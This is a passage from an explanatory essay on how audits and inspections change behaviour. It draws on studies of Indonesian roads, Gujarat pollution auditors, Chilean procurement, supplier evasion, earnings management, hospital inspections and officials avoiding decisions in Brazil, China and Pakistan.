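An audit cannot deter anyone who expects the auditor to conceal what he finds. In Indonesia, Olken compared the auditors' checklists with his engineers' measurements and found that villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, so the auditors were at least not completely corrupt. Brazil's auditors earn good federal salaries and work in teams of about ten, so they are difficult to bribe. However, Zamboni and Litschig cite an Indian programme in which a charity recorded whether nurses came to work. Absence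 fell at first, but within eighteen months its own administrators had made the programme ineffective.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the incentives of the auditors themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too, and AI developers often contract directly with outside assessors. In Gujarat, factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At most plants, the required measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

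The experiment lasted two years and included 473 plants. In the 233 plants that received the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had drawn at random.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
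- **Back-checks.** Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of the false figures lay just below the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change in incentives altered their behaviour, and the improvement did not depend on selecting more honest auditors.

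Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Before the reform, more frequent visits would have done little to deter them, because the chance of detection stays close to zero if the auditor always reports compliance.

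All four changes came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. The researchers have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved the reports further in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment. The experiment also cannot show whether assigning auditors to plants at random would have been enough without back-checks, because an auditor who no longer depends on the plant for his fee might still skip the measurements to save effort.

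### Misconduct that auditors can recognise

These researchers measured misconduct that could be defined in advance and checked, such as too little rock in a road or smoke above a legal limit. Olken took his own measurements, as did Duflo's team, so nobody could improve the results by tidying the files. The two Brazilian studies depend on what auditors noticed and how they classified it. Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had learned from an earlier audit to hide corruption better and found no support for the idea, but researchers who use audit reports cannot detect fraud that the auditors missed.

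Some harmful decisions break no rule. A mayor may follow every purchasing procedure and still put a clinic where few people need it, to please the landowner. The waterworks director's tender would also count as an improvement in the Brazilian data, even if the old main burst in the meantime.

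## How effort and misconduct move to what auditors do not check

People who expect an audit can do the examined work better, or they can move effort and misconduct to places where auditors look less. Researchers call the second response displacement. In the Indonesian villages that Olken studied, officials who stole less money seem to have given more road jobs to their relatives. Displacement can also be honest, because an official who dislikes criticism has reason to choose whichever way of working gives auditors least to criticise. Purchasing officers in Chile seem to have done this, against their government's wishes.

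### A secret score in Chile

Chilean public bodies make most of their purchases through auctions or direct contracts. In an auction, the body publishes its selection criteria and any qualified firm can bid. In a direct contract, the body picks the supplier itself, usually after getting a single quote, and gives one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency or the lack of any other supplier. By 2010 the government was urging officers to hold more auctions, and the national comptroller assumed that its audits would, if anything, also lead to more auctions.

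Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found the opposite. They used the way the comptroller chose whom to audit in 2011 and 2012. The comptroller sorted public bodies by their risk of breaking the rules and gave those at medium risk an importance score based on measures of size, such as budget and staff numbers. Each of its internal units monitored a group of bodies, and a small central team divided each group's range of scores into three equal parts. A body just above a dividing line was more likely to be audited than one just below it. The bodies did not know the score existed, so they could not stay under a line on purpose.

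Crossing the line raised the share of bodies audited by 15.8 to 19.3 percentage points, depending on the calculation. Auctions accounted for about two-thirds of spending just below the line, and 6.9 to 8.9 points less just above it. The share spent through direct contracts rose by 6.1 to 7.7 points. Over half of that rise came from contracts that officers justified as emergencies, which had made up only about 1 percent of spending. Auditors find this justification hard to disprove, partly because an officer can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. Neither total spending nor the mix of products changed noticeably.

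The shift also affected who won the contracts. Most of the lost auctions had attracted more than three bidders, while the added direct contracts needed only one quote. The chance that a contract went to a firm new to that public body fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, from about 17 percent. Large firms and firms from other regions also won less often. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent among some goods with clear units, such as litres of fuel. The price result is only suggestive, because goods with clear units made up about 2 percent of spending and Gerardino and colleagues looked for a price rise only among those where the shift away from auctions was largest. They also could not rule out that officers had bought better-quality goods.

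The comptroller audited only about 30 percent of the bodies just above the line, so the average fall of 7 to 9 points understates the effect on an audited body. Researchers can estimate that effect by dividing the fall in auction spending by the rise in the share audited. For example, dividing 6.9 points by 0.181 gives a fall of 38 points, and other versions of the calculation give up to 49. Gerardino and colleagues warn readers not to rely on these figures, because the rise in audits is uncertain. The estimated rise of 18.1 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 32 points. If the true rise was 32 points, each audit reduced auction spending by 22 points. If it was 5, the reduction would be 138 points, which is impossible. The evidence that audits pushed spending away from auctions is therefore much stronger than the evidence on the size of the shift.

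The shift grew during the year of the audit and was largest around the turn of the next year, when most audits had already ended. In the second year it was about half as large and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is surprising if officers had learned something lasting about how auditors work. The comparison bodies may have caught up, since the comptroller audited many of them a year later and officers in different bodies talk to each other. In that case, the measured difference shrank because the distortion had spread. Audited bodies may also have gone back to auctions as staff left or came to expect a new checklist.

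### Why auctions produced more findings

The comptroller's checklist contained 53 checks that applied mainly to auctions, such as confirming that the call for bids gave the full name and email address of the officer in charge. For direct contracts, there were between 4 and 7 such checks, depending on the contract's size. Further checks applied to every kind of purchase.

Ordinary audit files listed only the faults found, so the comptroller ran extra audits in 2015 in which auditors recorded every check they made. They used the same checklist and examined 105 contracts at 18 public bodies. The auction figures below adjust for differences in the product, the size of the purchase and similar factors.

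| | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found per contract | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Contracts marked for formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

About 90 percent of the additional checks on auctions concerned how the body had awarded the contract, which is where auctions and direct contracts differ most. Auditors found a fault in roughly 9 percent of checks under both procedures, which suggests that officers ran auctions about as carefully as direct contracts and that auditors checked more things in auctions. The difference in formal investigations could be due to chance.

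Officers would have little reason to care about this if audit findings did them no harm. In 2021 Gerardino and colleagues surveyed purchasing officers whose organisations had recently been audited and received 213 replies, a response rate of 27 percent. Fewer than a fifth thought criminal penalties, demotion or dismissal were very likely after an infraction, but 66 percent expected a reprimand from their supervisor and 45 percent expected damage to their career. 73 percent rated such findings at least as bad as earning 5 percent less the following year. The survey took place a decade after the audits studied in the paper, so it shows only that the motive is plausible.

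Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that officers may have relaxed because they expected the auditors to stay away for a while. But the comptroller audited nearly half of the audited bodies again the next year, and only 4.2 percent of surveyed officers thought contracts made during an audit year were less likely to come under scrutiny. The other is that the audit may have left officers too busy to organise auctions. But the median officer spent five hours on the whole audit, and fewer than 4 percent said an audit had ever delayed them so much that they had to declare an emergency.

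In Brazil, by contrast, officials who faced a higher risk of audit made fewer purchases through restricted procedures. Those officials risked prison for rigging a purchase, whereas Chilean officers could usually find a permitted reason to avoid an auction. Chile also had much less corruption, and most officers there probably faced more risk from clerical errors than from prosecution. The Brazilian study also measured how officials responded to a warning, while the Chilean study measured how officers behaved after they had seen auditors at work.

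### An example with equal error rates

Suppose that an officer gets any given step of a purchase wrong 5 percent of the time. An auction has 40 steps and a direct contract has 10. The number of findings she can expect when an auditor examines a purchase is

findings = steps × error rate × chance that the auditor notices an error

An official whose auditor notices every error can expect 2 findings per auction and 0.5 per direct contract. Even if she halved her error rate by working more carefully, she would still average 1 finding per auction, twice as many as a careless colleague averages per direct contract, so switching to direct contracts protects her better than taking more care.

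Now suppose the auditor examines one purchase in five, and each finding costs the officer the equivalent of $100 in reprimands and extra work. An auction then costs her $40 on average and a direct contract $10. The table shows how remedies that Gerardino and colleagues suggest would affect these invented figures.

| Audit rule | Expected cost of an auction | Expected cost of a direct contract |
|---|---|---|
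| Original rule | $40 | $10 |
| Check a random 10 of the auction's 40 steps | $10 | $10 |
| Examine four in five direct contracts | $40 | $40 |
| Make a finding in a direct contract four times as costly | $40 | $40 |
| Test whether the emergency was real | $40 | $10 if real, $40 if invented |

These rules all remove the officer's incentive to invent an emergency, but each has a drawback. An auditor who checks only a quarter of the steps will miss three-quarters of the errors in auctions, including some that conceal a rigged result, though he could use the time he saves to examine more purchases. Examining more direct contracts takes more time, but the extra work is manageable if there are few of them. Chile's comptroller made a change of this kind in response to the study. Heavier penalties for faults in direct contracts would also fall on officers who make an ordinary slip during a real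 flood.

Checking whether the emergency was real avoids that unfairness, because it makes direct contracts more costly only for officers who misuse them. The figures in the last row assume that the auditor recognises half of invented emergencies and that each one recognised costs the officer $300. If he recognised only one in ten, each would have to cost her $1,500 to deter her equally. This remedy therefore depends on a judgement that auditors find difficult, unlike the check for a missing email address, which anyone can do.

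Even if audits were equally burdensome for auctions and direct contracts, many officers would prefer direct contracts because auctions are more work. Error rates may also differ. If officers made four times as many mistakes per step in direct contracts, the two procedures would produce the same number of findings under the original rule.

The same incentive can arise wherever people choose between a short procedure and a longer one that leaves more records. A doctor might avoid a treatment that requires more paperwork, and an AI developer that documents its safety tests in detail gives an evaluator more to criticise.

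### Hiding violations

The Chilean officers used a procedure that the law allowed, but an organisation can also break the rules and conceal it. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, recall that Volkswagen executives had software developed to evade US emission tests when they found that a new engine would not meet the limits. Factories that supply large brands can use software that produces two sets of reports, or discharge wastewater through hidden pipes, according to Newswise.

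A brand that discovers this might respond by auditing its suppliers more thoroughly. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, showed with a mathematical model that the supplier may then take less care to prevent harm. In the model, a supplier can protect its contract by making the factory safe or by hiding the dangers, and both cost money. Care helps the supplier to pass the audit only if the auditor would otherwise have seen the danger:

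value of care in passing the audit = value of the contract × thoroughness of the audit × chance that hiding fails

A more thorough audit raises the second term but also gives the supplier more reason to hide dangers, which lowers the third. If the third term falls by a larger proportion than the second rises, the supplier takes less care. Plambeck and Taylor call this the backfiring condition. Whether it holds depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises as the supplier hides more, but it holds whenever the supplier is already likely to hide dangers successfully.

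In a simplified version of the model, a contract is worth $100,000 to a supplier. Making the factory safe with probability r costs $60,000 × r², and hiding a danger with probability h costs $50,000 × h². The supplier chooses r and h to earn as much as possible. Thoroughness is the chance that the auditor notices a danger nobody has hidden.

| Thoroughness of the audit | Factory is safe | Hiding would succeed | Supplier passes the audit |
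|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 17% | 86% |
| 60% | 29% | 43% | 76% |
| 95% | 16% | 80% | 84% |

Raising thoroughness from 20 to 60 percent makes the factory safer, but raising it to 95 percent undoes most of the improvement because the supplier then spends its money on hiding. With these cost formulas, safety starts to fall once hiding succeeds half the time. The last column would mislead a buyer, since the supplier passes more often at 95 percent thoroughness than at 60, even though its factory is more dangerous.

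The model also predicts that a buyer can make the factory safer by paying less, if the backfiring condition holds. If the contract in the last row were worth $70,000 instead of $100,000, the supplier would have less reason to pay for hiding, and the chance of a safe factory would rise from 16 to 29 percent. This contradicts the common view that low prices force suppliers to neglect safety. In the model the supplier can always afford both kinds of effort, which may not be true of a small factory with debts.

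Penalties can backfire too. A buyer that makes its supplier pay compensation after an accident has less to lose, so it may audit less, and the supplier may end up taking less care. Wang and colleagues trace the more general idea that a high penalty encourages people to evade audits to work by Malik in 1990. In their solution, the buyer pays part of the repair costs of any supplier that reports a problem at once, so that the supplier's share never exceeds the cost of evading an audit. That share rises over time up to this limit. The buyer then audits after a random delay, and if the audit finds nothing, the share drops and the cycle starts again. To set the limit correctly, a buyer would have to know how much evasion costs, which suppliers have a strong incentive to hide.

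Plambeck and Taylor offer only anecdotal evidence that the backfiring condition is common, and how often it holds in real factories is unknown. Nike wrote in its 2012 sustainability report that monitoring often "only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems" (quoted in Supply Chain Digest, 2017). Nike had long experience of such audits, but its remark does not show that the audits made suppliers less careful.

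Supplier audits miss a good deal. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, and when the supplier paid for the audit. Better factories might be more willing to pay for their own audits, which would explain part of the last result. But that result also fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

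### Moving to another line of the accounts

A company that has to correct one figure can often offset the correction by changing another. In Ecuador, the tax authority compared companies' reported revenue with information from other sources and notified companies whose figures did not match. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied how the companies amended their returns in *Dodging the Taxman*. The companies raised their reported revenue, and when the notice gave the authority's estimate, they matched it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue.

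Suppose a company reports an extra $100,000 of sales and $96,000 of costs. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it owes only $1,000 more, instead of the $25,000 it would owe on the sales alone. Some of the costs may have been real, since a company that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on the goods. But it would be a strange coincidence if the real unreported costs almost equalled the unreported sales. The authority could check revenue against other people's records but had much less information about costs. The notices were not full audits, but an auditor who can verify only one side of an account faces the same problem.

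Managers of listed companies can also change the business itself to get the figures they want. Much of a company's reported profit depends on accruals, which are entries for money earned or owed but not yet paid. A manager who needs another $2 million of profit this year might assume that more customers will pay their debts, but an auditor can question that assumption. The manager might instead postpone $2 million of research, or offer discounts in December to bring forward next year's sales. Accountants call this real earnings management. The auditor has little to object to, because the company really did postpone the research and sell the goods, and the accounts record both correctly.

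Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, examined US companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on accounts and audits after several large frauds. Manipulation through accruals grew steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased after it. Companies that had barely reached an important profit target, and so were more likely to have manipulated their results, relied less on accruals and more on real earnings management after the Act than similar companies had before it.

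The timing suggests that managers replaced one method with the other. But the Act applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, which left no good unaffected group for comparison. The Act also increased penalties for executives, and the frauds had made investors and auditors more suspicious, so stricter audits may account for only part of the change. If managers did switch methods, the accounts became more accurate, but shareholders may have lost more, because a company can reverse an optimistic estimate of its customers' debts the following year but may never recover a year of lost research.

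### Good behaviour while inspectors are present

Effort can also move from one week to another. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months, usually for about a week. They watch how staff treat patients and check matters such as infection control and record-keeping. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used older patients' insurance records to compare admissions during these visits with admissions to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

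Of the patients who entered hospital during a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the reduction was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted reduction was larger, at 0.38 points. The visits were unannounced, so patients could not have planned around them, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals admitted fewer or healthier patients.

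The researchers could not establish what staff had done differently, but they suggest that staff may have paid closer attention or allowed fewer distractions while the inspectors were watching. Several measures of patient safety, including some infections and complications, did not change detectably. The interval for all hospitals also comes close to zero, so the true effect might be tiny.

If the result is right, hospital staff could provide better care than they usually did, but each surprise inspection led them to do so only while the inspectors were there. Hospitals may still keep up a higher standard all year because inspectors could arrive in any week, but a comparison between neighbouring weeks cannot detect such an effect. The study also does not show that care was worse after the inspectors left than it would have been without the visit.

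### Power's claim about auditable traces

Auditing spread rapidly in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely observe the work that matters to the public, such as teaching or nursing. Instead, they examine the systems an organisation uses to control that work, and those systems have to leave evidence that an outsider can check. Organisations therefore learn, he argued, to produce such evidence, including written procedures, signed forms and performance figures. An audit can then reassure the public without revealing much about the quality of the work.

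Power described two ways auditing can go wrong, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit away from its real work, for example by having a special office produce the documents while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, people organise the work itself around what auditors can check. A teacher who fills in lesson plans she never uses is an example of decoupling. It would be colonisation if she dropped class discussions because they leave nothing to put in the file.

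His evidence came largely from documents and other people's studies of particular professions, and he did not measure how organisations would have behaved without audits. Later research supports parts of his argument. The clearest case of decoupling is in Ecuador, where companies reported the revenue figure the tax authority wanted to see but paid little more tax. Suppliers that keep a second set of records do the same thing deliberately, although nobody knows how many do.

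The Chilean results look more like colonisation, because officers changed how they bought things to suit the auditor's checklist. But Power's argument implies that paperwork should increase after an audit, and these officers chose the procedure that left less of it. Real earnings management also fits colonisation, though much besides auditing changed in 2002.

The hospital study is harder to reconcile with the idea that audits mainly produce paperwork. Tidying files alone would not have saved any patients, though the return to normal within weeks suggests that the inspections had little effect on everyday routines. The experiments in Indonesia and Gujarat are stronger evidence against a general version of Power's claim, because both teams took their own measurements and found real improvements. However, Gujarat's old system of yearly reports with false readings was much as Power describes.

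## How fear of audit makes public officials avoid decisions

The Chilean purchasing officers who avoided auctions still bought what their offices needed. Officials can also protect themselves by buying nothing, leaving a permit unsigned or letting a budget lapse. If they buy nothing, there is no purchasing file for an auditor to find fault with. A performance audit may criticise a ministry for doing too little, but it seldom names the person who failed to act.

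### The choice between acting and waiting

An honest official with a useful project has no bribe to weigh against the risk of an audit. He will go ahead if

reward for acting > expected penalty for acting − expected penalty for waiting

Suppose the head of a rural hospital could buy a scanner whose benefit to patients exceeds its cost by $200,000. The satisfaction of having it is worth $500 to him. If he buys it, there is a 10 percent chance that auditors will find a fault in the purchase, which would cost him $10,000 in legal fees and lost promotion. If he doesn't, there is a 1 percent chance that he will be blamed for the lack of a scanner, which would cost him the same amount. The table shows his choice and how it would change under different rules.

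| Change | Reward for acting | Expected penalty for acting | Expected penalty for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $1,000 | $100 | Wait |
| Halve the penalty for honest mistakes | $500 | $500 | $100 | Act |
| Train staff, so that the chance of a fault falls to 3% | $500 | $300 | $100 | Act |
| Raise the chance of blame for waiting to 10% | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Act |

The patients' $200,000 affects the honest official's choice only through the $500 of satisfaction it gives him. A corrupt colleague who expected a $5,000 kickback on the scanner would buy it even if his expected penalty were four times the honest official's. An audit programme can therefore stop an honest purchase without stopping a corrupt one.

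Tanis (2018), in *Compliance shocks under low bureaucratic capacity*, modelled the same asymmetry mathematically. In the model, a senior official decides how much to attempt, but subordinates' mistakes can push the result above or below what the official intended. If the punishment is the same for overshooting the permitted range as for falling short of it, a higher risk of punishment moves the official towards the middle of the range. If only overshooting is punished, the official attempts less, to leave room for subordinates' errors, and may end up further from what the elected politicians wanted.

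In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that people pay more attention to failures than to comparable successes, so officials and politicians often gain more by avoiding blame than by earning credit. They may present events favourably or hand responsibility to someone else. They may also choose ways of working that attract little blame, such as following a written protocol whatever the circumstances, deciding in a group, or not offering a service that could go wrong. The book classifies these strategies but does not measure how often fear of audit leads to them. Hood also points out that avoiding blame can be useful, since people who fear blame may take sensible precautions.

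### Unspent money in Brazil

Tanis tested his model on Brazil's audit lottery. Using records of 3,200 to 3,800 municipalities a year from 2006 to 2012, he compared the budget each municipality had planned with what it paid out. In the years after an audit, municipalities spent 1.5 to 2 percent less of their planned budget than they otherwise would have. Much of that budget goes to salaries, pensions and debt payments, which officials can hardly postpone. The fall lasted two to three years and equalled 10 to 15 percent of capital spending, which Tanis uses as a rough measure of what officials can freely decide.

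Over a slightly later period, an audit also made it about 10 percentage points more likely that federal prosecutors would sanction someone in the municipality. Officials faced no comparable sanction for leaving money unspent.

Tanis found no clear relationship between how much a municipality's spending fell and how much wrongdoing auditors had found there. If municipalities had spent less because they had stopped paying inflated prices, spending should have fallen most where auditors had found the most wrongdoing. The fall also did not depend on whether the mayor could stand for re-election, which suggests that officials' behaviour explains it more than electoral tactics do. The warned mayors in Zamboni and Litschig's study did not spend much less, but a fall of 2 percent would be hard to detect among 120 municipalities.

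According to the abstract of a 2016 study by Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros, reprinted in DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016), the audit programme greatly reduced inflated invoices and rigged purchases in federal health transfers, but hospital beds and immunisation coverage got worse. Spending fell so much that corruption per dollar spent went up. We would expect this if honest officials gave up purchases more readily than corrupt ones, although the researchers did not test that explanation. They suggested instead that officials had lost interest in purchases they could no longer profit from, or that they feared punishment for procedural mistakes.

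Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, tried to separate these motives using records of individual contracts in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. Spending fell by as much as 29 percent in contracts where the official had experienced an audit but the supplier had not. The comptroller's office had also randomly assigned training in public management to some municipalities. Trained officials made fewer invoicing and billing mistakes and did not cut spending on new contracts, so fear of mistakes seems to partly explain the cuts. But lost bribes seem to have mattered too. After an audit, over-invoicing rose in existing contracts, particularly among trained officials, who may have learned where auditors were less likely to notice it.

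Suppliers that had experienced an audit in one municipality shifted business to others, where they sold up to 23 percent more and over-invoicing rose. Lichand and Fernandes calculate that past audits seem to reduce the probability of over-invoicing in federal and state transfers by about 6 percent if one ignores this shift, but raise it by 0.65 percent if one counts it. The lottery studies that compare audited municipalities with others may therefore overstate how much corruption the audits removed.

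Later research on the same lottery found that health improved. Ramos, Nichter and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality*, used official records of deaths from 2001 to 2015, when 1,949 municipalities underwent an audit. Audits reduced deaths of children under five by 0.48 per municipality each year (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.81), or about 6 percent. The reduction appeared only in deaths from preventable causes. More women also had at least seven prenatal visits.

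Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since officials might stop buying at first and later spend the money better. Ramos and colleagues detected no effect on deaths in the first year after an audit, but found 0.84 fewer deaths in the tenth. Lichand and Fernandes found worse health outcomes, including more preventable deaths, in municipalities within 75 kilometres of an audit in the previous year. The result from Ramos and colleagues is better evidence on the long-term effect of an audit on the place audited, although it does not rule out an early fall in purchases. The lottery decided which municipalities they counted as audited, whereas a municipality's chance of being near an audit also depends on how many neighbours it has, so researchers have to adjust for location.

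### Anti-corruption inspections in China

China's Communist Party has used a much harsher form of scrutiny since late 2012. Provincial discipline committees send teams to county governments for several weeks, usually with only a few days' notice. These are investigations rather than audits, because the inspectors look for individual offenders and can end their careers or help get them arrested. The inspectors also enforce party discipline and administrative rules that have little to do with bribery, and their own promotion can depend on how many cases they uncover.

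Wang (2022), in *Frightened Mandarins*, used records of 545,753 plots of public land to examine how 2,905 such inspections affected the land offices of Chinese counties between 2012 and 2017. These offices propose plots for auction to developers, an important source of local revenue. In the month after an inspection, officials proposed about 15 percent less land than those in other counties, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. When Wang compared counties with the same history of earlier inspections, the fall was larger, about 25 to 40 percent, and lasted into the third and fourth months.

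According to Wang, officials with heavy workloads rely on shortcuts, such as borrowing money from one project's budget for another or skipping paperwork, so even an official who takes no bribes may have broken many rules. A common saying among the officials Wang interviewed is "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes." They told Wang that doing less work reduced the chance of attracting an inspector.

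The inspections were not randomly assigned, but Wang argues that their timing depended largely on matters such as when team leaders were available. He also found that counties about to be inspected had been proposing about as much land as similar counties. His tests suggest that a fall in corruption does not explain the result, though they depend on how well he could measure corruption. Residents may also lose nothing from fewer land auctions if some of the projects were wasteful.

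Scrutiny of this kind does not always reduce work. *From Gray Income to Maternal and Infant Health Gains* reports that drug spending fell sharply in Chinese hospitals after anti-corruption inspections, while fees for services rose. The paper attributes this to doctors replacing lost kickbacks from drug companies with income from more legitimate care, including prenatal care. Doctors who can earn more by treating more patients have an incentive to act that land officials on fixed salaries lack.

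### Less control for purchasing officers in Pakistan

An experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab tested the effect of giving officials more freedom. When a government office there buys something, its purchasing officer must submit the papers to the Accountant General, an independent federal agency, for a "pre-audit" before the supplier gets paid. The agency can delay payment for months by asking for more documents. Officers cited incomplete documents as a severe obstacle to their careers much more often than they cited overpaying, although the government's stated aim was value for money.

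Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of the offices took part. Officers in the autonomy group received about $1,000 in petty cash that they could spend without the accountant's prior approval, and a list that limited which documents the accountant could demand for other purchases. Officers in a second group could win bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group had both the autonomy and the chance of a bonus, and the fourth had neither. The researchers compared the prices the groups paid for 25 simple goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, after adjusting for the exact type of item.

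Autonomy reduced the prices offices paid by 8 to 9 percent without changing what they bought or how much. Bonuses alone reduced prices by about 3 percent, which could be due to chance. Autonomy made no difference where the accountant approved purchases promptly, but reduced prices by up to 20 percent where many approvals waited until the last month of the financial year. Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the experiment, so it deserves less confidence than the average effect.

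They explain the results with a model in which an officer and an accountant can each be either good or bad, where a bad one may be corrupt or merely slow. The researchers used these invented prices to illustrate it:

| | Good accountant | Bad accountant | No accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Bad officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A good accountant saves money by restraining a bad officer, who would otherwise pay 123. A bad accountant makes even a good officer pay 135, because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, or because the accountant wants a bribe to approve the payment. If half of the officers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without accountants, 121.5 if half of the accountants are bad, and 106.5 if all of them are good.

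The experiment is better evidence about delay than about fear. Suppliers may have charged less because they were paid sooner, even if the officers' attitude to risk had not changed. Petty cash purchases could also still be audited after the end of the year, under the same documentation requirements, yet officers got better prices. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, recommends more freedom before a purchase and a rigorous audit afterwards.

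### Officials' opinions of audits

Reichborn-Kjennerud surveyed 353 Norwegian civil servants about the national audit office's performance audits, and a majority found them useful. Civil servants were more likely to find an audit useful if they agreed with the auditors' criteria and assessments and had been able to influence the process. They did not find a report less useful when someone had used it to hold them to account.

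*Resistance to control* (2013), which uses the same survey, found that officials in ministries were less positive about performance audits than those in the agencies below them, and that top executives were more negative than middle managers. Officials with more exposure to the audits were generally more negative. *Supreme audit institutions in a high-impact context* combined surveys from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and found that officials thought the audits had led to changes and improvements. Raudla and colleagues (2016) found that officials in Estonia also mostly regarded performance audits as useful.

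These answers are consistent with the evidence from Brazil and China. Performance audits in Nordic countries usually criticise programmes and rarely threaten anyone with prosecution, so officials have less to fear. The surveys also asked whether audits were useful, not whether officials had dropped projects because of them. Officials who agreed with the auditors may have called the audit useful because it supported their own view.

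### Laws that protect officials who act

Some governments have changed the law to make acting less risky for officials. In Italy, the Court of Auditors can order officials to repay public losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence. In 2020, Decree-Law 76 temporarily removed liability for gross negligence when officials acted but kept it when they failed to act, so waiting became legally riskier than making an honest mistake. The government extended this rule several times, until the end of 2025.

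Law 1 of January 2026 introduced permanent limits on liability. Italian officials are again liable for gross negligence both when they act and when they fail to act, but the law defines it more narrowly. It also normally caps what they must repay at 30 percent of the loss or twice their gross annual salary, whichever is lower. Supporters say these rules make officials more willing to make decisions, but no published study appears to have measured this effect. The 2020 rule would be hard to evaluate because it covered all officials at once, while Italy was spending emergency money and then European recovery funds.

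In Brazil, critics of strict control speak of a "blackout of pens", meaning that officials no longer dare to sign anything. Law 13,655 of 2018 made officials personally liable for decisions and technical opinions only in cases of intent or gross error, and required reviewers to consider the practical difficulties officials had faced. The federal audit court has read the law narrowly, holding that officials must still compensate the treasury for losses caused by ordinary negligence. Legal scholars have studied how the court applies the law, but the claim that officials now decide more readily seems to remain untested. The measured falls in Brazilian spending all predate the law.

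South Korea uses the term "active administration" for officials who take initiative in the public interest. Since 2015, the law on its Board of Audit and Inspection has exempted these officials from sanctions if things go wrong, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. Officials can also ask for the auditors' opinion before they decide, and those who follow it are generally safe. For the hospital head in the example, such advice would make a later finding less likely, as training would.

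Koreans also disagree about policy audits, in which the board examines major government decisions, often after a change of president. The board audited one large river engineering project several times under successive governments. Critics say that such audits punish civil servants for carrying out the previous government's policies, while defenders say that without them costly decisions would go unexamined. In July 2025 the office of President Lee Jae-myung said it wanted to end policy audits, and the following month the board said it would stop them. Ministries publicise successful examples of active administration, but these cannot show what the officials would have done without immunity, and there appears to be no available measurement of how immunity affects their decisions.

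### Fear as an excuse

Officials who dislike scrutiny have good reason to say that it frightens them, because this gives them an explanation for late work and an argument for fewer audits. A corrupt official who has stopped buying because he can no longer take a cut is unlikely to say so. According to Wang, China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in 2019 that officials must not use the fight against corruption as an excuse for inaction.

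The measured falls in activity show that audit sometimes does make officials do less, but they may have reasons other than an honest fear of mistakes. The Brazilian training results are the most direct evidence on motives, and they point to both fear and the loss of bribes. The negative opinions of senior Norwegian officials are equally ambiguous, since they have more to lose from criticism, whether fair or unfair.

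Waiting may also be the right decision. An official who postpones a purchase because he cannot explain why he chose the supplier is doing what an auditor would want. Some officials also have little opportunity to wait. The Indonesian villages had already planned their roads when they learned of the audit, so Olken's results provide little evidence about whether the prospect of an audit would have stopped them from starting.

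Governments could learn more about why officials delay by offering training or an auditor's advice before they reduce liability. An official who fears making an honest mistake should welcome the help and then go ahead, while one who merely dislikes scrutiny would probably find another reason to delay. The difference matters because reducing liability for honest mistakes also helps an official who can pass off a favour to a friend as one.

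## Whether audit and supervision make companies and banks take fewer risks

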